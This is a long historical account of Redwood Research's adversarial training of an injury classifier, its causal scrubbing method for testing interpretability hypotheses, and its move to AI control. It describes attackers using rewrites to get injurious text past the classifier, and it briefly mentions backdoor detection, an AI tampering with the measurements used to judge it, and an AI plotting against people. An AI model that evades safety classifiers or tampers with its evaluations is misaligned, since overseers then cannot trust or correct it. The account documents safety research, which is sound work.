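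The follow-up experiments count against a strong version of the fourth lesson. Most of the rewrites used in training were injurious, so a classifier that could reliably recognise a rewrite by its style should have scored nearly all of them above 50 per cent, but this one scored nearly all of them below that. A weaker version may well be right, because with a threshold of 0.2 per cent, even a slight rise in score from odd wording could get a rewrite blocked. One could test this by checking whether the classifier blocks harmless rewrites about as often as injurious ones, but Ziegler and colleagues chart only the missed injuries for the rewrites.

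### Was it a negative result?

Ziegler said the project had not shown adversarial training to be ineffective, because poor choices in the training process could explain the weak results. In the September post, he concluded only that one shouldn't expect robustness in a difficult setting "while making lots of mistakes".

This is a good defence for some of the findings. The team had not trained the classifier on blatant failures like the exploding eyes, so their persistence is weak evidence about whether such training would have fixed them. The classifier's failure to learn from the rewrites might also be due to its size. In the discussion of the announcement, dmz had pointed out that 4,900 labels are not many for a model with 304 million parameters, and that much bigger models should learn more from each example. The training procedure is another possible cause, since the team made only one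 pass through the data, though it repeated the injurious snippets.

However, two remedies that the team had already tried did not help. Ziegler and colleagues repeated the adversarial examples three to five times more often, so that the ordinary snippets would not outweigh them, and saw almost no effect. They also changed the formula that penalises mistakes during training. Under the usual formula, raising an injurious snippet's score from 50 to 100 per cent reduces the penalty as much as raising it from 1 to 2 per cent, although only the second change would matter with a threshold of 2 per cent. The new formulas produced very similar classifiers. These trials were informal, but they suggest that the cause was not too little weight on the adversarial examples. It may have been the model's size, or that so many of the examples were ambiguous.

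Quintin Pope, commenting on the correction, tried Thomas's passage on GPT-3, a far larger model. GPT-3 got it wrong when Pope asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but it found the death when he had it work through the text one step at a time. Thomas replied that another model's success was unsurprising, because he had built the passage to fool Redwood's classifier. He thought the important question was how easily someone with the same tool could find a passage that fooled the other model. Thomas was right that one caught example is little evidence of robustness. But GPT-3's first answer suggests that a bigger model might not have been enough either without a better way of using it.

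Other problems would have remained even with a large model and good execution. dmz wrote that adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples, but the test was too small to show whether it had. A better classifier would have missed even fewer injuries, so it would have needed an even larger test. dmz seems to have recognised this, and wrote that the most exciting direction for future projects was techniques that can find errors "even when they're extremely rare".

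The results also depended on who was attacking. With the same tool, Redwood's researchers could write examples with direct injuries, while the contractors mostly produced indirect ones. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this partly to the researchers' different heuristics, and call the dependence on particular attackers a serious limitation. Better training for the contractors would have narrowed the gap, but a new attacker could still have had a new idea. A bigger model would not have settled the borderline cases, because the labellers disagreed about them.

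Ziegler was right that the project did not refute adversarial training. But the team could have built a much better classifier and still been unable to show that it almost never failed. The project was also unlikely to produce evidence against the method, because the team could attribute most disappointing results to its own mistakes. The team still described adversarial training as one of the most promising ways to prevent rare catastrophic failures.

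### Simpler tasks

A commenter asked why Redwood was ending the project instead of applying the lessons to it. Ziegler answered that changing the task and training the generator would have meant starting over, and that the team could learn faster in simpler settings. The team had therefore moved to tasks in which attackers could still use any input but a program could check whether an output was catastrophic. This gave up some realism to get results without waiting for contractors.

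The team wanted to know which optimisation techniques would find adversarial examples in language models. It also planned to test two of its own lessons. The first test was whether a model has to train on the worst failures, or whether training on weaker attacks protects it against stronger ones. The second was how much frequent retraining matters, since a few batches of more varied examples might do as well. Finally, the team wanted to know whether any simple form of relaxed adversarial training works. In this variant, the attacker can produce something easier to find than an actual input that makes the model fail, such as a description of such an input or a pattern of activations inside the network.

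This work had begun by August, when Ziegler told Filan that Redwood's interpretability researchers were examining some of the small models his team had adversarially trained. They had used what they found inside the models to construct a few attacks, though he called these results very preliminary.

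## Causal scrubbing, 2022

In 2022, Redwood Research complained that interpretability researchers, including its own, tested their explanations with ad hoc experiments that differed from paper to paper.

One team zeroed out the signals that a small network seemed to use for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and the network's performance collapsed. A team at Redwood proposed a circuit to explain how GPT-2 picks which of two names should end a sentence. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value and checked that the circuit could still pick the right name. Other researchers added random noise to GPT-2's activations, then removed it piece by piece to find where the model stores facts. An Anthropic paper on attention heads that continue repeated phrases offered six lines of evidence.

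Such results were hard to compare, because a reader had to understand both the network and the explanation in depth and then rely on judgement to evaluate each one. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues add in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that ablation usually shows which components matter, but not what information each one processes. Redwood wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a programmer states a rule that a program should obey and a tool checks it automatically.

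Redwood presents causal scrubbing as a general form of ablation. It says the GPT-2 project on names, which also produced a related technique called path patching, strongly inspired the method. It also credits the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, with the view that an explanation of a network is an argument that later arguments can overturn. In the discussion of the post, a reader pointed to similar Stanford work on causal abstraction.

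### What a hypothesis contains

The researchers first choose a behaviour to explain, which they define as the average of a function f over a dataset D. The function gives a number for each input. Usually f is the model's loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer, so they are trying to explain why the model's average loss on D is so low.

They write both the model and the explanation as computational graphs. Such a graph has a node for each step of a calculation and arrows that show which results feed into which steps. A hypothesis has three parts:

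- G is the graph of the model, including the calculation of the loss. Researchers may redraw it in more or less detail, as long as it still gives the same result on every input in D.
- I, the interpretation, is a simpler graph whose nodes compute things that people understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- c is a mapping that pairs each node of I with a node of G. Two nodes of I can't share a partner, and wherever I has an arrow, G must have one between the partner nodes.

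Under the hypothesis, any node or arrow in G without a counterpart in I is unimportant for this behaviour.

The mapping does not specify how the network encodes a node's value. If a node of I computes whether a number is greater than 3, the network could represent "yes" as 1, as −17 or as a long list of numbers. The test only requires that whenever the node of I has the same value on two inputs, the network's activations on those inputs are interchangeable. Redwood acknowledges that this is weaker than what researchers usually have in mind, which is that the activation represents the value.

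### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

If an activation carries only whether the first number is greater than 3, then replacing its value on an input that starts with 5 with its value on an input that starts with 8 should not change the model's behaviour. If an activation carries nothing relevant, you can replace it with its value on any input at all. Every hypothesis about what the activations carry therefore implies a set of swaps that should not change the behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can at the same time and measures how much the model's performance drops.

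One component of a network often feeds several others, and each may use a different part of its output. The algorithm therefore treats the graph as a tree, in which every route from the input to the output has its own copy of the components along it and its own copy of the input. If all the copies of the input are the same, the tree gives the same output as the original network. The algorithm can also change the input on one route without changing it on the others.

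The procedure works back from the output:

1. Draw a random reference input from the dataset. Its correct answer is the one you will use to score the result.
2. Start at the output and consider each node that feeds into it.
3. If such a node has a partner in the interpretation, work out the partner's value on the reference input. Then draw a random input on which the partner has the same value. This becomes the reference input for that branch, and you repeat the procedure from there.
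4. If the node has no partner, draw any input from the dataset and use the node's activation on that input. Unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share one random input.
5. Once every branch has reached an input, run the calculation forward through the tree and record f.
6. Do this for many reference inputs and take the average.

The sharing rule in step 4 is partly a convention. If every unimportant node had its own random input, the result would depend on whether someone drew a layer as one node or eight.

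Chan and colleagues prove that this procedure has the highest entropy (a measure of randomness) of all the ways to choose inputs for the tree that give each node of the interpretation the same mixture of values as in a normal run. To see why the mixture stays the same, suppose a node's value is "yes" on 60 per cent of the dataset. Then 60 per cent of the reference inputs have a "yes" there, and the algorithm replaces each with a random input that also has one. The new inputs therefore follow the same distribution as the dataset, and so do the inputs one step further back. The only change is that the branches no longer share information beyond what the interpretation requires.

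The result is easier to read on a scale. Redwood uses the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) ÷ (L_baseline − L_model)

Here L_model is the loss of the untouched model, and L_scrubbed is its average loss after the swaps. L_baseline is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs, so that each output is scored against another input's answer. A hypothesis that preserves the model's performance scores 100 per cent, and one that does no better than shuffling scores 0. The score can also be negative or exceed 100 per cent, so it isn't a true fraction.

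### A worked example

A simplified version of Redwood's own example can be worked out by hand. Each input is three whole numbers, and the right answer is "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. In the model, node A outputs 1 if the first number is greater than 3, and node B does the same for the second number. Node C processes the third. Node D receives all three results and outputs "true" if A or B is 1, regardless of C's result.

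Suppose that each number is greater than 3 on half of the inputs, independently of the others, and let f be the error rate. The model never makes a mistake, so L_model is 0. Three quarters of the answers are "true", so if you shuffle the outputs, an output and an answer will disagree 2 × ¾ × ¼ = 37.5 per cent of the time, which is the baseline.

We start with the correct hypothesis and the reference input (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is "true". For D, you may use any input whose answer is also "true", such as (8, 0, 4). For A, you need an input whose first number is greater than 3, because 8 is. You draw (9, 2, 1), and A outputs 1. For B, you need an input whose second number is 3 or less, because 0 is. You draw (6, 1, 5), and B outputs 0. C gets a random input. D combines these results and outputs "true", which is right. D will be right for every other reference input too, so the error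 rate stays at 0 and the hypothesis scores 100 per cent.

Now suppose the hypothesis is that the model uses only the first number, so that A matters and B does not. The reference input is (2, 6, 7), whose answer is "true" because of the 6. Under this hypothesis, you may use any input for D whose first number is 3 or less, so A outputs 0. B gets a random input, so it outputs 1 only half the time, and D is wrong the other half. When the reference input's first number is greater than 3, A outputs 1 and D is right whatever B outputs. The scrubbed model therefore fails on half of the inputs whose first number is 3 or less, which is 25 per cent of all inputs. The hypothesis recovers only (37.5 − 25) ÷ 37.5, or a third, of the performance, which shows that it is wrong.

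But the test can't catch every mistake. If no input in the dataset starts with a 4, the false hypothesis that A checks for numbers greater than 4 allows the same swaps as the true one, so it also scores 100 per cent. The nearly empty hypothesis that the model as a whole outputs the right answer scores 100 per cent too, because it allows no swaps inside the model. A low score is evidence against a hypothesis, but a high score means only that the swaps tested revealed no fault, and it has to be interpreted in light of how specific the hypothesis is.

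### Why not zero or the mean?

Researchers had usually tested whether a component matters by setting its output to zero or to its average. Redwood argues that this tests the wrong claim. People who call a component unimportant usually mean that what it computes about this particular input doesn't affect the answer. The network could still work worse without the component, because other components may depend on getting the kind of number it normally provides. Resampling tests the intended claim more directly because it removes only the connection to the current input.

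Suppose a component always outputs either 10 or −10. Replacing its output with the average, 0, gives the rest of the network a value it never received during training, so the network's response could be anything. Chan and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a number and happens to predict a higher one when a component's output is replaced with its average. The replacement will look harmful on inputs where the model already guesses too high and helpful on inputs where it guesses too low. Neither result shows whether the component carries relevant information.

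Setting a component to zero can also hide its importance. Some networks are trained with dropout, which randomly sets components to zero. Such a network may have a backup that takes over when the main component outputs zero, so a researcher who sets the main component to zero will see little change and the component will look useless. A resampled output would not activate the backup, and the network's performance would fall.

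### The parenthesis checker

Redwood first applied the method to a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one, as in "(())" but not "())(". The model was right on 99.99 per cent of the random strings the team used for its tests.

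The team had already worked out an explanation by other means. A program can check whether a string of parentheses is balanced by reading it from right to left and counting. The string must have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the opening ones read so far must never outnumber the closing ones. The researchers believed that the model did roughly this. Its attention heads move information between positions in the string. Two of them seemed to compare the totals, and another seemed to check the order.

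Chan and colleagues tested increasingly detailed versions of this account:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| (a) Two heads compare totals, one checks the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| (b) As (a), but the first two also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| (c) As (b), plus where the first two heads get their information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
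| (d) As (b), plus what the order-checking head receives from each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| (e) As (d), with a more accurate description of that information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| (f) The detailed accounts of all three heads together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Description (b) corrects description (a). A string such as ")(()" has equal totals but starts with the wrong parenthesis, and the two heads treated such strings as unbalanced. Once the hypothesis reflected this, the scrubbed model's loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65. The two descriptions agree on most strings, so a mistaken one still scores well. Chan and colleagues admit that they would not have known anything was wrong if they had seen only the 88 per cent score.

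The later hypotheses are more specific. In (c), the first two heads get their information from an earlier head that calculates p, the proportion of parentheses that are opening ones. Each opening parenthesis contributes a vector (a list of numbers) h_open, each closing one contributes h_close, and the head averages them, so its output is roughly p·h_open + (1 − p)·h_close. The two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, which simplifies the output to about (2p − 1)(h_open − h_close)/2. When the team kept only this predicted part and swapped the remainder freely, the score stayed at 88 per cent. This supports the formula, but most of that score did not depend on the earlier head, because it fell only to 84 per cent when the team took the head's whole output from a random string.

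Hypothesis (d) scored worse because it allowed so many swaps. The order-checking head can classify a string as unbalanced based on a single position, and the test gave it information from up to 40 different strings. If the description of that information was slightly wrong, at least one position was likely to falsely indicate imbalance. The scrubbed model's loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. Part of the error arose because the earlier head also gave some weight to parentheses before the current position, which hypothesis (e) accounted for.

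The complete hypothesis, (f), combined up to 51 different strings in one run and recovered 72 per cent. That figure makes the explanation look more complete than it was. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so a program that gave every string a 26 per cent chance of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57, which scores 87 per cent on Redwood's scale. It can score that high because the shuffled baseline has a very high loss. The model is nearly always very confident, and confident answers add heavily to the loss when matched with the wrong strings. The scrubbed model keeps much of that confidence, so its mistakes also add heavily to its loss. The explanation did capture something real, as the scrubbed model's accuracy was 82 per cent, against 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced".

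In one experiment, the researchers started from (d) and made the hypothesis more specific by splitting what the order-checking head receives at each position into four parts and swapping each part separately. A more specific hypothesis should be harder to satisfy, but the score rose from 77 to 84 per cent, because a string that happened to carry a false sign of imbalance now supplied only some of the parts, and the other strings diluted the sign. Chan and colleagues rejected the higher score because anyone who allows the parts to come from different strings must also allow them to come from the same string, in which case the score is 77 per cent again.

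### Induction heads

For the other case study, Redwood chose a behaviour that researchers already thought they understood: how a small language model continues repeated phrases such as "Harry Potter". The attention heads that do this are called induction heads. The model had two layers of eight attention heads each.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. It computes a query from the current position and a key from each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies. Suppose a text has mentioned Mr. Dursley and has now reached "Mrs. Durs". The model splits "Dursley" into three pieces, called tokens: "D", "urs" and "ley". On the standard account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the first "ley" carries a record that "urs" came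 before it. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer matches its query with that record and copies "ley" forward as the prediction.

The team tested the account on passages ending in tokens after which repetition usually helps predict the next token. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* explains that the baseline differed from the one used for the parenthesis checker. The model's loss on these passages was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the team replaced the output of the two induction heads with their output on another passage. The scores measure how much of this 0.053 difference a hypothesis preserves, so they can't be compared with the parenthesis checker's scores.

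The standard account implies that the queries and values come straight from the tokens, and that the keys come only from the head that records the previous token. The team tested these claims separately and then together, and revised the hypothesis several times:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Adds the usual effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
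| 2. Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Replaces this with a simple description of three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account preserved only about a third of what the induction heads contribute, and its claim about queries scored worst. In every row, the combined score is within two points of the product of the three separate scores. This makes sense if the head needs a good query, a good key and a good value at the same time, because then the errors multiply. Testing each claim separately can therefore be misleading, since scores of 79 and 90 per cent look respectable even when the combined score is low.

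The revisions show how the method can guide research. The second hypothesis reflects a guess that the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" do in the Dursley example. The third recovered 91 per cent, but the team was not satisfied, because the score had risen only by leaving four heads alone without explaining them. Three of these heads mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, a copy of a token provides the same information as the token itself, so the fourth hypothesis treats these three heads as if they attended only to the current position. This lowered the score by five points but gave a definite account of what the three heads do.

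The last revision concerns the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The team wrote a short rule that sorted positions into typical and atypical ones, based on nearby quotation marks and a few common words, and allowed swaps only within each group. The team calls this rule clearly somewhat wrong, since atypical positions don't all behave the same way, but it still raised the score from 86 to 89 per cent.

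Redwood asked some of the researchers behind the original induction heads paper to guess the 35 per cent figure, and their guesses were roughly right, so they apparently knew that the standard account was a simplification. But readers of that account could not have known how much it left out, which causal scrubbing measured. Redwood believed that it would have been much harder to reach such a precise hypothesis, or to trust it, with ad hoc tests alone.

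The changes that raised the figure from 35 to 89 per cent also made the explanation harder to read. The standard account fits in a few sentences, whereas the final hypothesis mostly lists the routes along which information may travel, usually without specifying what the information means. In the formal version of most of these hypotheses, the interpretation is the model's own graph with some arrows removed. The post acknowledges that the result is neither fully specific nor fully understandable to people.

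### The limits Redwood conceded

Causal scrubbing is limited in what it can test, partly because it swaps activations only between inputs that match exactly. If a component represents a continuous quantity such as temperature, a researcher might expect 20.1 degrees to be a fair substitute for 20.2, but the algorithm will not make that swap. Redwood calls this inconsistent because the method requires perfect matches but accepts hypotheses with imperfect scores. Redwood had tried a version that allows approximate swaps but had not decided how to combine two such hypotheses.

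The dataset may also contain no suitable match. Redwood gives the example of a hypothesis about texts with a certain first name at three specified positions and a certain surname at three others. The dataset may contain only one such text, leaving nothing to swap it with. Running time is another obstacle, because the algorithm visits a component once for every route through it, and in the worst case the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

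A more serious limit is that a false hypothesis can score well even with plenty of data. For example, two omissions can cancel out. Chan and colleagues describe a model in which an induction head adds 10 to the score of the next word, an opposing head subtracts 3 and the rest of the network adds 3. The total is 10, so a hypothesis that mentions only the induction head appears to explain everything. They doubt that omissions often cancel like this by chance, but it could happen if a researcher keeps adding helpful components to a hypothesis until the hypothesis scores well.

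Their most extreme example is a game in which a model is given a number and asked whether a scrambled version of it ends in 0 or 1, which it cannot work out. In easy games, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses and earns 0.5 points on average. In hard games, a right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know" and earns nothing. If half of the games are hard, its average is 0.25 points.

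Under the false hypothesis, the model gives the correct answer in hard games and its own guess in easy ones. If the correct answer in a hard game is 1, the algorithm looks for other games in which, according to the hypothesis, the model would also answer 1. Half of these are hard games, in which the model really answers "I don't know". The other half are easy games in which it happened to guess 1. In hard games, the scrubbed model therefore earns 10 points half the time and never loses any. In easy games, its average falls to 0.25 because half of its guesses turn into "I don't know". Its overall average is about 2.6 points, more than ten times what the real model earns, because the hypothesis supplies it with answers that the real model could not have found.

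Chan and colleagues proposed handling such cases by adding an opponent, an idea they credit largely to ARC. The opponent may add details to a hypothesis, which rules out some of the swaps. If the score then changes a lot, the original hypothesis had left out something important. In the guessing game, the opponent could require hard games to be swapped only with other hard games, and the false gain would disappear. Much like the contractors who attacked the injury classifier, the opponent searches for failures that random sampling may miss.

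The team could not yet make this work in general. Researchers may redraw a model's graph in any way that leaves its outputs unchanged, and both case studies relied on this, for instance to split a head's output into a predicted part and a remainder. But if the opponent redraws the graph differently, there may be no way to combine the two hypotheses. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it. Chan and colleagues also suspected that no efficient test could reject every false explanation.

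Redwood's researchers nevertheless recommended causal scrubbing as the default test for explanations of a network until a better one was found. They also advised checking whether an explanation helps to predict the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs or to construct adversarial examples. Redwood expected to use causal scrubbing for much of its later interpretability research, but gave up that research within months.

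## Why Redwood left both lines of work, late 2022 to 2023

Most of the public evidence about the decision comes from the podcast that Shlegeris and Greenblatt published in January 2026. They recorded it about five months earlier, two to three years after the events. By then both were known for other research, which may have made the earlier work look worse in hindsight. Critics of Redwood reported in March 2023 that it was already moving away from interpretability, which supports the podcast's account of the timing, but the reasons are harder to confirm.

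Redwood's leaders say they split its research in two in late 2021 because they thought the injury project had gone well. Shlegeris now calls that judgement a little premature. One group continued with adversarial training and the other took up interpretability. Shlegeris led the interpretability group, according to his interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He had wanted to work on interpretability partly because he thought he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, but he now says this was far from the most relevant skill.

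### Low scores and small heuristics

Causal scrubbing caused some of the doubts. Redwood applied it to explanations researchers had given over the years, and Shlegeris recalls that the scores looked "pretty unimpressive" and shook the team. He gives no figures, but the 35 per cent for the standard account of induction heads is consistent with his recollection. Greenblatt says the literature had led them to expect a much deeper understanding, but he allows that they may have read it carelessly. A careless reading is plausible, since some of the researchers behind the induction heads account had roughly guessed its score.

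Redwood had raised that score only by making the explanation harder to read, and Greenblatt ran into a similar difficulty in a study Redwood never published.

He wanted to know how small language models predict whether the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was". He picked the question because this prediction accounts for a relatively large part of the models' loss. He thinks other researchers tend to pick behaviours that look easy to explain, and then divide the model up in ways that highlight the parts they can understand.

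The models had two to four layers, and Greenblatt rewrote their calculations as sums of terms. The first-order terms captured how individual words affect the prediction, and the higher-order terms captured more complicated interactions. He read a lot of web text to work out what the terms responded to, and looked for terms he could simplify or set to zero. He got furthest with specially built models that used polynomials, which are easier to split into terms.

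Greenblatt found many small heuristics. In one that he remembers, the model paid slightly more attention to a word if it was capitalised. Other terms subtracted corrections from the simpler ones. A model would be expected to learn many heuristics because each clue helps it predict the next word. For example, a date in the past makes "was" a little more likely, and a definition favours "is". Greenblatt saw no easy way to write the heuristics down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

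This is weak evidence about interpretability in general. Nobody outside Redwood can check the study, the models were tiny, and Greenblatt has forgotten many of the details. His method may also have caused some of the mess. Fifth-order terms lead to enormous calculations, and he now suspects that dividing a model up this way does not match how the model works. Larger models seem to him mostly no easier to understand, but he warns that the results may not fully transfer to them.

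Shlegeris has a more general argument for pessimism. Biologists can treat a protein as a unit because its parts are attached, and so interact far more with each other than with the rest of the cell. He doubts that neural networks contain any comparable units above the level of their basic mathematical operations. If they don't, every simpler description of a network will leave a lot out. Greenblatt replies that proteins are not such a good unit for many purposes either, and that none of this rules out hope.

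### December 2022

Shlegeris dates his change of mind about interpretability to around December 2022. During a week's break in a training programme Redwood was running on the subject, he wondered whether it deserved so much of Redwood's effort. Greenblatt remembers that they were already much more pessimistic before the programme began, so Shlegeris probably started changing his mind earlier and finished that week.

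Redwood's researchers also asked what interpretability would be useful for, and looked for problems that nobody could solve without examining a model's internals. For many of these problems, the first project worth trying did not involve producing explanations that people could understand. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an outsider's critical essay that was circulating by 2023, had already suggested that Redwood may have stopped for a similar reason. It argues that anything you want to do with interpretability is probably better done without it.

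Redwood had a similar experience around early 2023, when Greenblatt and others tried to detect backdoors at run time. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger, and they wanted to notice when this happened during use. They began with complicated methods, some inspired by causal scrubbing, and eventually found that simple baselines did better. Greenblatt regrets that they took so long to find out. Simple methods also worked best in a later project on detecting when an AI has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it.

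These results count against causal scrubbing as a source of practical tools, at least for backdoors. They do not show that it was bad at its original purpose, which was testing explanations. But Redwood had hoped that explanations would eventually be useful, so it mattered that causal scrubbing did worse than a baseline. Shlegeris says the team became much more insistent on trying the simplest method first and comparing everything else with it.

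Shlegeris also gives a reason that has more to do with Redwood than with the field. If people understood networks perfectly, they could check whether an AI was plotting against them and, if so, not use it. Ambitious interpretability researchers therefore aim for something close to complete success. Shlegeris thinks that he and Greenblatt are better at planning for messier situations, in which a company is in a hurry and has few resources for safety.

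Shlegeris says that in hindsight he would have approached interpretability the way biologists approached the first microscopes, by running many simple experiments and reporting whatever looked interesting. He thinks it would have been better still for Redwood not to work on interpretability at all. Greenblatt finds that view reasonable but wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and become too reluctant to attempt ambitious research.

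### The end of the adversarial training project

The follow-up that Redwood announced in September 2022 produced little. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised the team, wrote in 2023 that it had tried several simpler settings, made less progress than it wanted over several months, and stopped. He thought it should have been able to decide that after one or two months. The delay came partly from not knowing the literature well enough, since the team spent a few weeks stuck on a version of a standard problem. Greenblatt had also worked on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, without using an actual model, but that work made no progress.

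Shlegeris and Greenblatt mostly blame themselves for how the original project went. It occupied all of Redwood's technical staff for about six months, and then four people until the end. Shlegeris says they should have assumed their first machine learning paper would go badly and chosen a project so short that this wouldn't matter, perhaps one month long with a definite product at the end. They should also have published sooner and set a lower bar for success. These criticisms are about how a new team learns, whereas the lessons of September 2022 were mostly about how to train a classifier.

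Steinhardt also criticises the design for taking on two hard tasks at once, because it let attackers use any input and relied on human judgement to define a failure. He recalls that Redwood cared mainly about the first task, so it could have started with failures that a program can check. The follow-up did that and still stalled. A simpler first project might have revealed the difficulty earlier, but it would not necessarily have overcome it.

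Neither man now thinks that robust classifiers were the wrong subject. Greenblatt says that Redwood should perhaps have written something like Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* in 2022 or 2023, and that this might have been "a huge win". Shlegeris says that in mid-2021 they were not yet thinking of language models as systems that answer questions, and that their definition of failure was artificial. Redwood gave up on robust classifiers around the time chatbots were giving companies a practical use for them.

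### The critique of March 2023

At the end of March 2023, an anonymous group published *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, starting with Redwood. The group included two technical AI safety researchers, one of them senior. They estimated that Redwood had received about $14 million for its own operations and judged its output underwhelming for that amount. They blamed a shortage of experienced machine learning researchers and said that much of Redwood's work had never been published. They also reported burnout and abrupt dismissals.

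The critics called the failure of the injury project "wholly unsurprising". Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend image classifiers against attacks. The best classifier on a standard test still got fewer than half of the images right when attackers made barely visible changes, and Redwood had let attackers change anything. The critics thought that more reading and more conversations with specialists could have saved a lot of time and money.

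Steinhardt replied that one can tell such a story about any ambitious project after it fails. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem and worked on it badly. The critics agreed that the choice of problem was not their main concern and revised the post. Another commenter, Dan H, thought the fairer comparison was with earlier projects in which people wrote examples to fool text models, including some at Meta. Someone who had worked on Redwood's project accepted this and reported fooling one of Meta's models by hand in about ten minutes, whereas fooling Redwood's had required the rewriting tool. That is one person's informal test, but a closer comparison than the one with images. The critics still had good grounds for doubting that Redwood would reach its original target.

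Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, conceded the main criticism of its management, calling growing too quickly Redwood's most important error so far. He said that Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both of Open Philanthropy, had warned him about it several times. According to the podcast, Redwood had planned to double its technical staff every six months, reached about 20 people including interns in 2022, and had four full-time staff by the time it wrote its first paper on AI control. Thomas disputed that the team had been ignorant of the field, saying it had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting.

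Thomas also called causal scrubbing Redwood's most significant output, well ahead of the paper on how GPT-2 chooses between names. The critics had liked that paper best. They found causal scrubbing more novel but were unsure whether it would lead to a workable method. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who joined the discussion, rated the two about equally and said causal scrubbing had influenced work at other safety-minded interpretability groups. Nanda was well placed to know, so this is some evidence that others learned from the method even as Redwood was leaving the field.

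*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply on the EA Forum, argued that accused people should be able to face their accusers and that anonymous attacks are easy to abuse. The critics had said they were anonymous because of professional risk, and had warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. Their anonymity makes their claims about workplace culture hard to assess. It matters less for their claims about the research and the pace of hiring, because Thomas and Steinhardt confirmed much of what they said on those subjects.

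### The case for patience

Many interpretability researchers drew a different conclusion from the same difficulties. In December 2023, Greenblatt and Shlegeris discussed the question with Nanda in a written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). According to the dialogue, a line of research should ideally have either a clear argument for its eventual usefulness or some contact with reality, most easily by getting better at a useful task over time. The sceptical side did not demand a detailed plan for how research would eventually reduce risk.

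Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, discusses such doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt a particular theory while it is new and untested, but that doubting theories in general is a bad long-term bet. He compares doing without scientific theories of AI to doing epidemiology without genetics. This is a good reason for somebody to study how networks work, but it does not show whether a nonprofit with a few researchers should do so, especially one that expects powerful AI soon.

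Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares that sense of urgency but draws the opposite conclusion. He says that understanding what models are thinking is of "overriding importance" and points out that people believed for decades that it was impossible. Greenblatt agrees that success would be valuable, but thinks mechanistic interpretability is very unlikely to solve most safety problems, given how fast the field has moved and how soon many people at Anthropic expect powerful AI. The disagreement is therefore largely about speed. Causal scrubbing scores for small models in 2022 show how incomplete some explanations were, but they can't settle the disagreement because they don't measure how quickly researchers would improve those explanations.

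Some who stayed have since moved closer to Redwood's position. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, and that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a similar change of course and recommends seeking empirical feedback on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. This resembles what Redwood decided in 2023. Nanda had discussed the matter with Redwood's researchers, so the conclusion was not wholly independent, but those who stayed also had years of their own results to draw on. They report that their skills and tools transfer well to neglected problems outside traditional mechanistic interpretability, so staying brought some benefit even without the deep understanding they had hoped for.

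Redwood itself turned during 2023 to AI control.

### Where the researchers went

According to Shlegeris, everyone working on adversarial training left Redwood as the research team shrank, and so did some of the people most excited about interpretability. He does not say where most of them went. The critics counted about ten departures by March 2023, including two people who had co-written the causal scrubbing report. The table lists the people whose later work is documented, including some who were not credited as authors on either project.

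| Person | Earlier role at Redwood | Later affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | Worked on both projects and led the interpretability research | Still at Redwood in 2025 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Worked on causal scrubbing and the "is" and "was" study | Still at Redwood in 2025 |
| Nate Thomas | Chief executive, and an attacker of the injury classifier | Moved to Redwood's other activities as the research team shrank |
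| Bill Zito | Chief operating officer and software engineer | Helping to run Constellation, Redwood's shared office, by 2023 |
| Shauna Kravec | Contributed to the injury project | Co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 paper on red teaming |
| Fabien Roger | Joined Redwood's later research | Left for Anthropic |

Of the two people with links to Anthropic, only Kravec had worked on the injury classifier, so the project's lessons had only a limited way to reach Anthropic through them. Shlegeris says Redwood also had serious talks about hiring Ethan Perez, who went to Anthropic instead.

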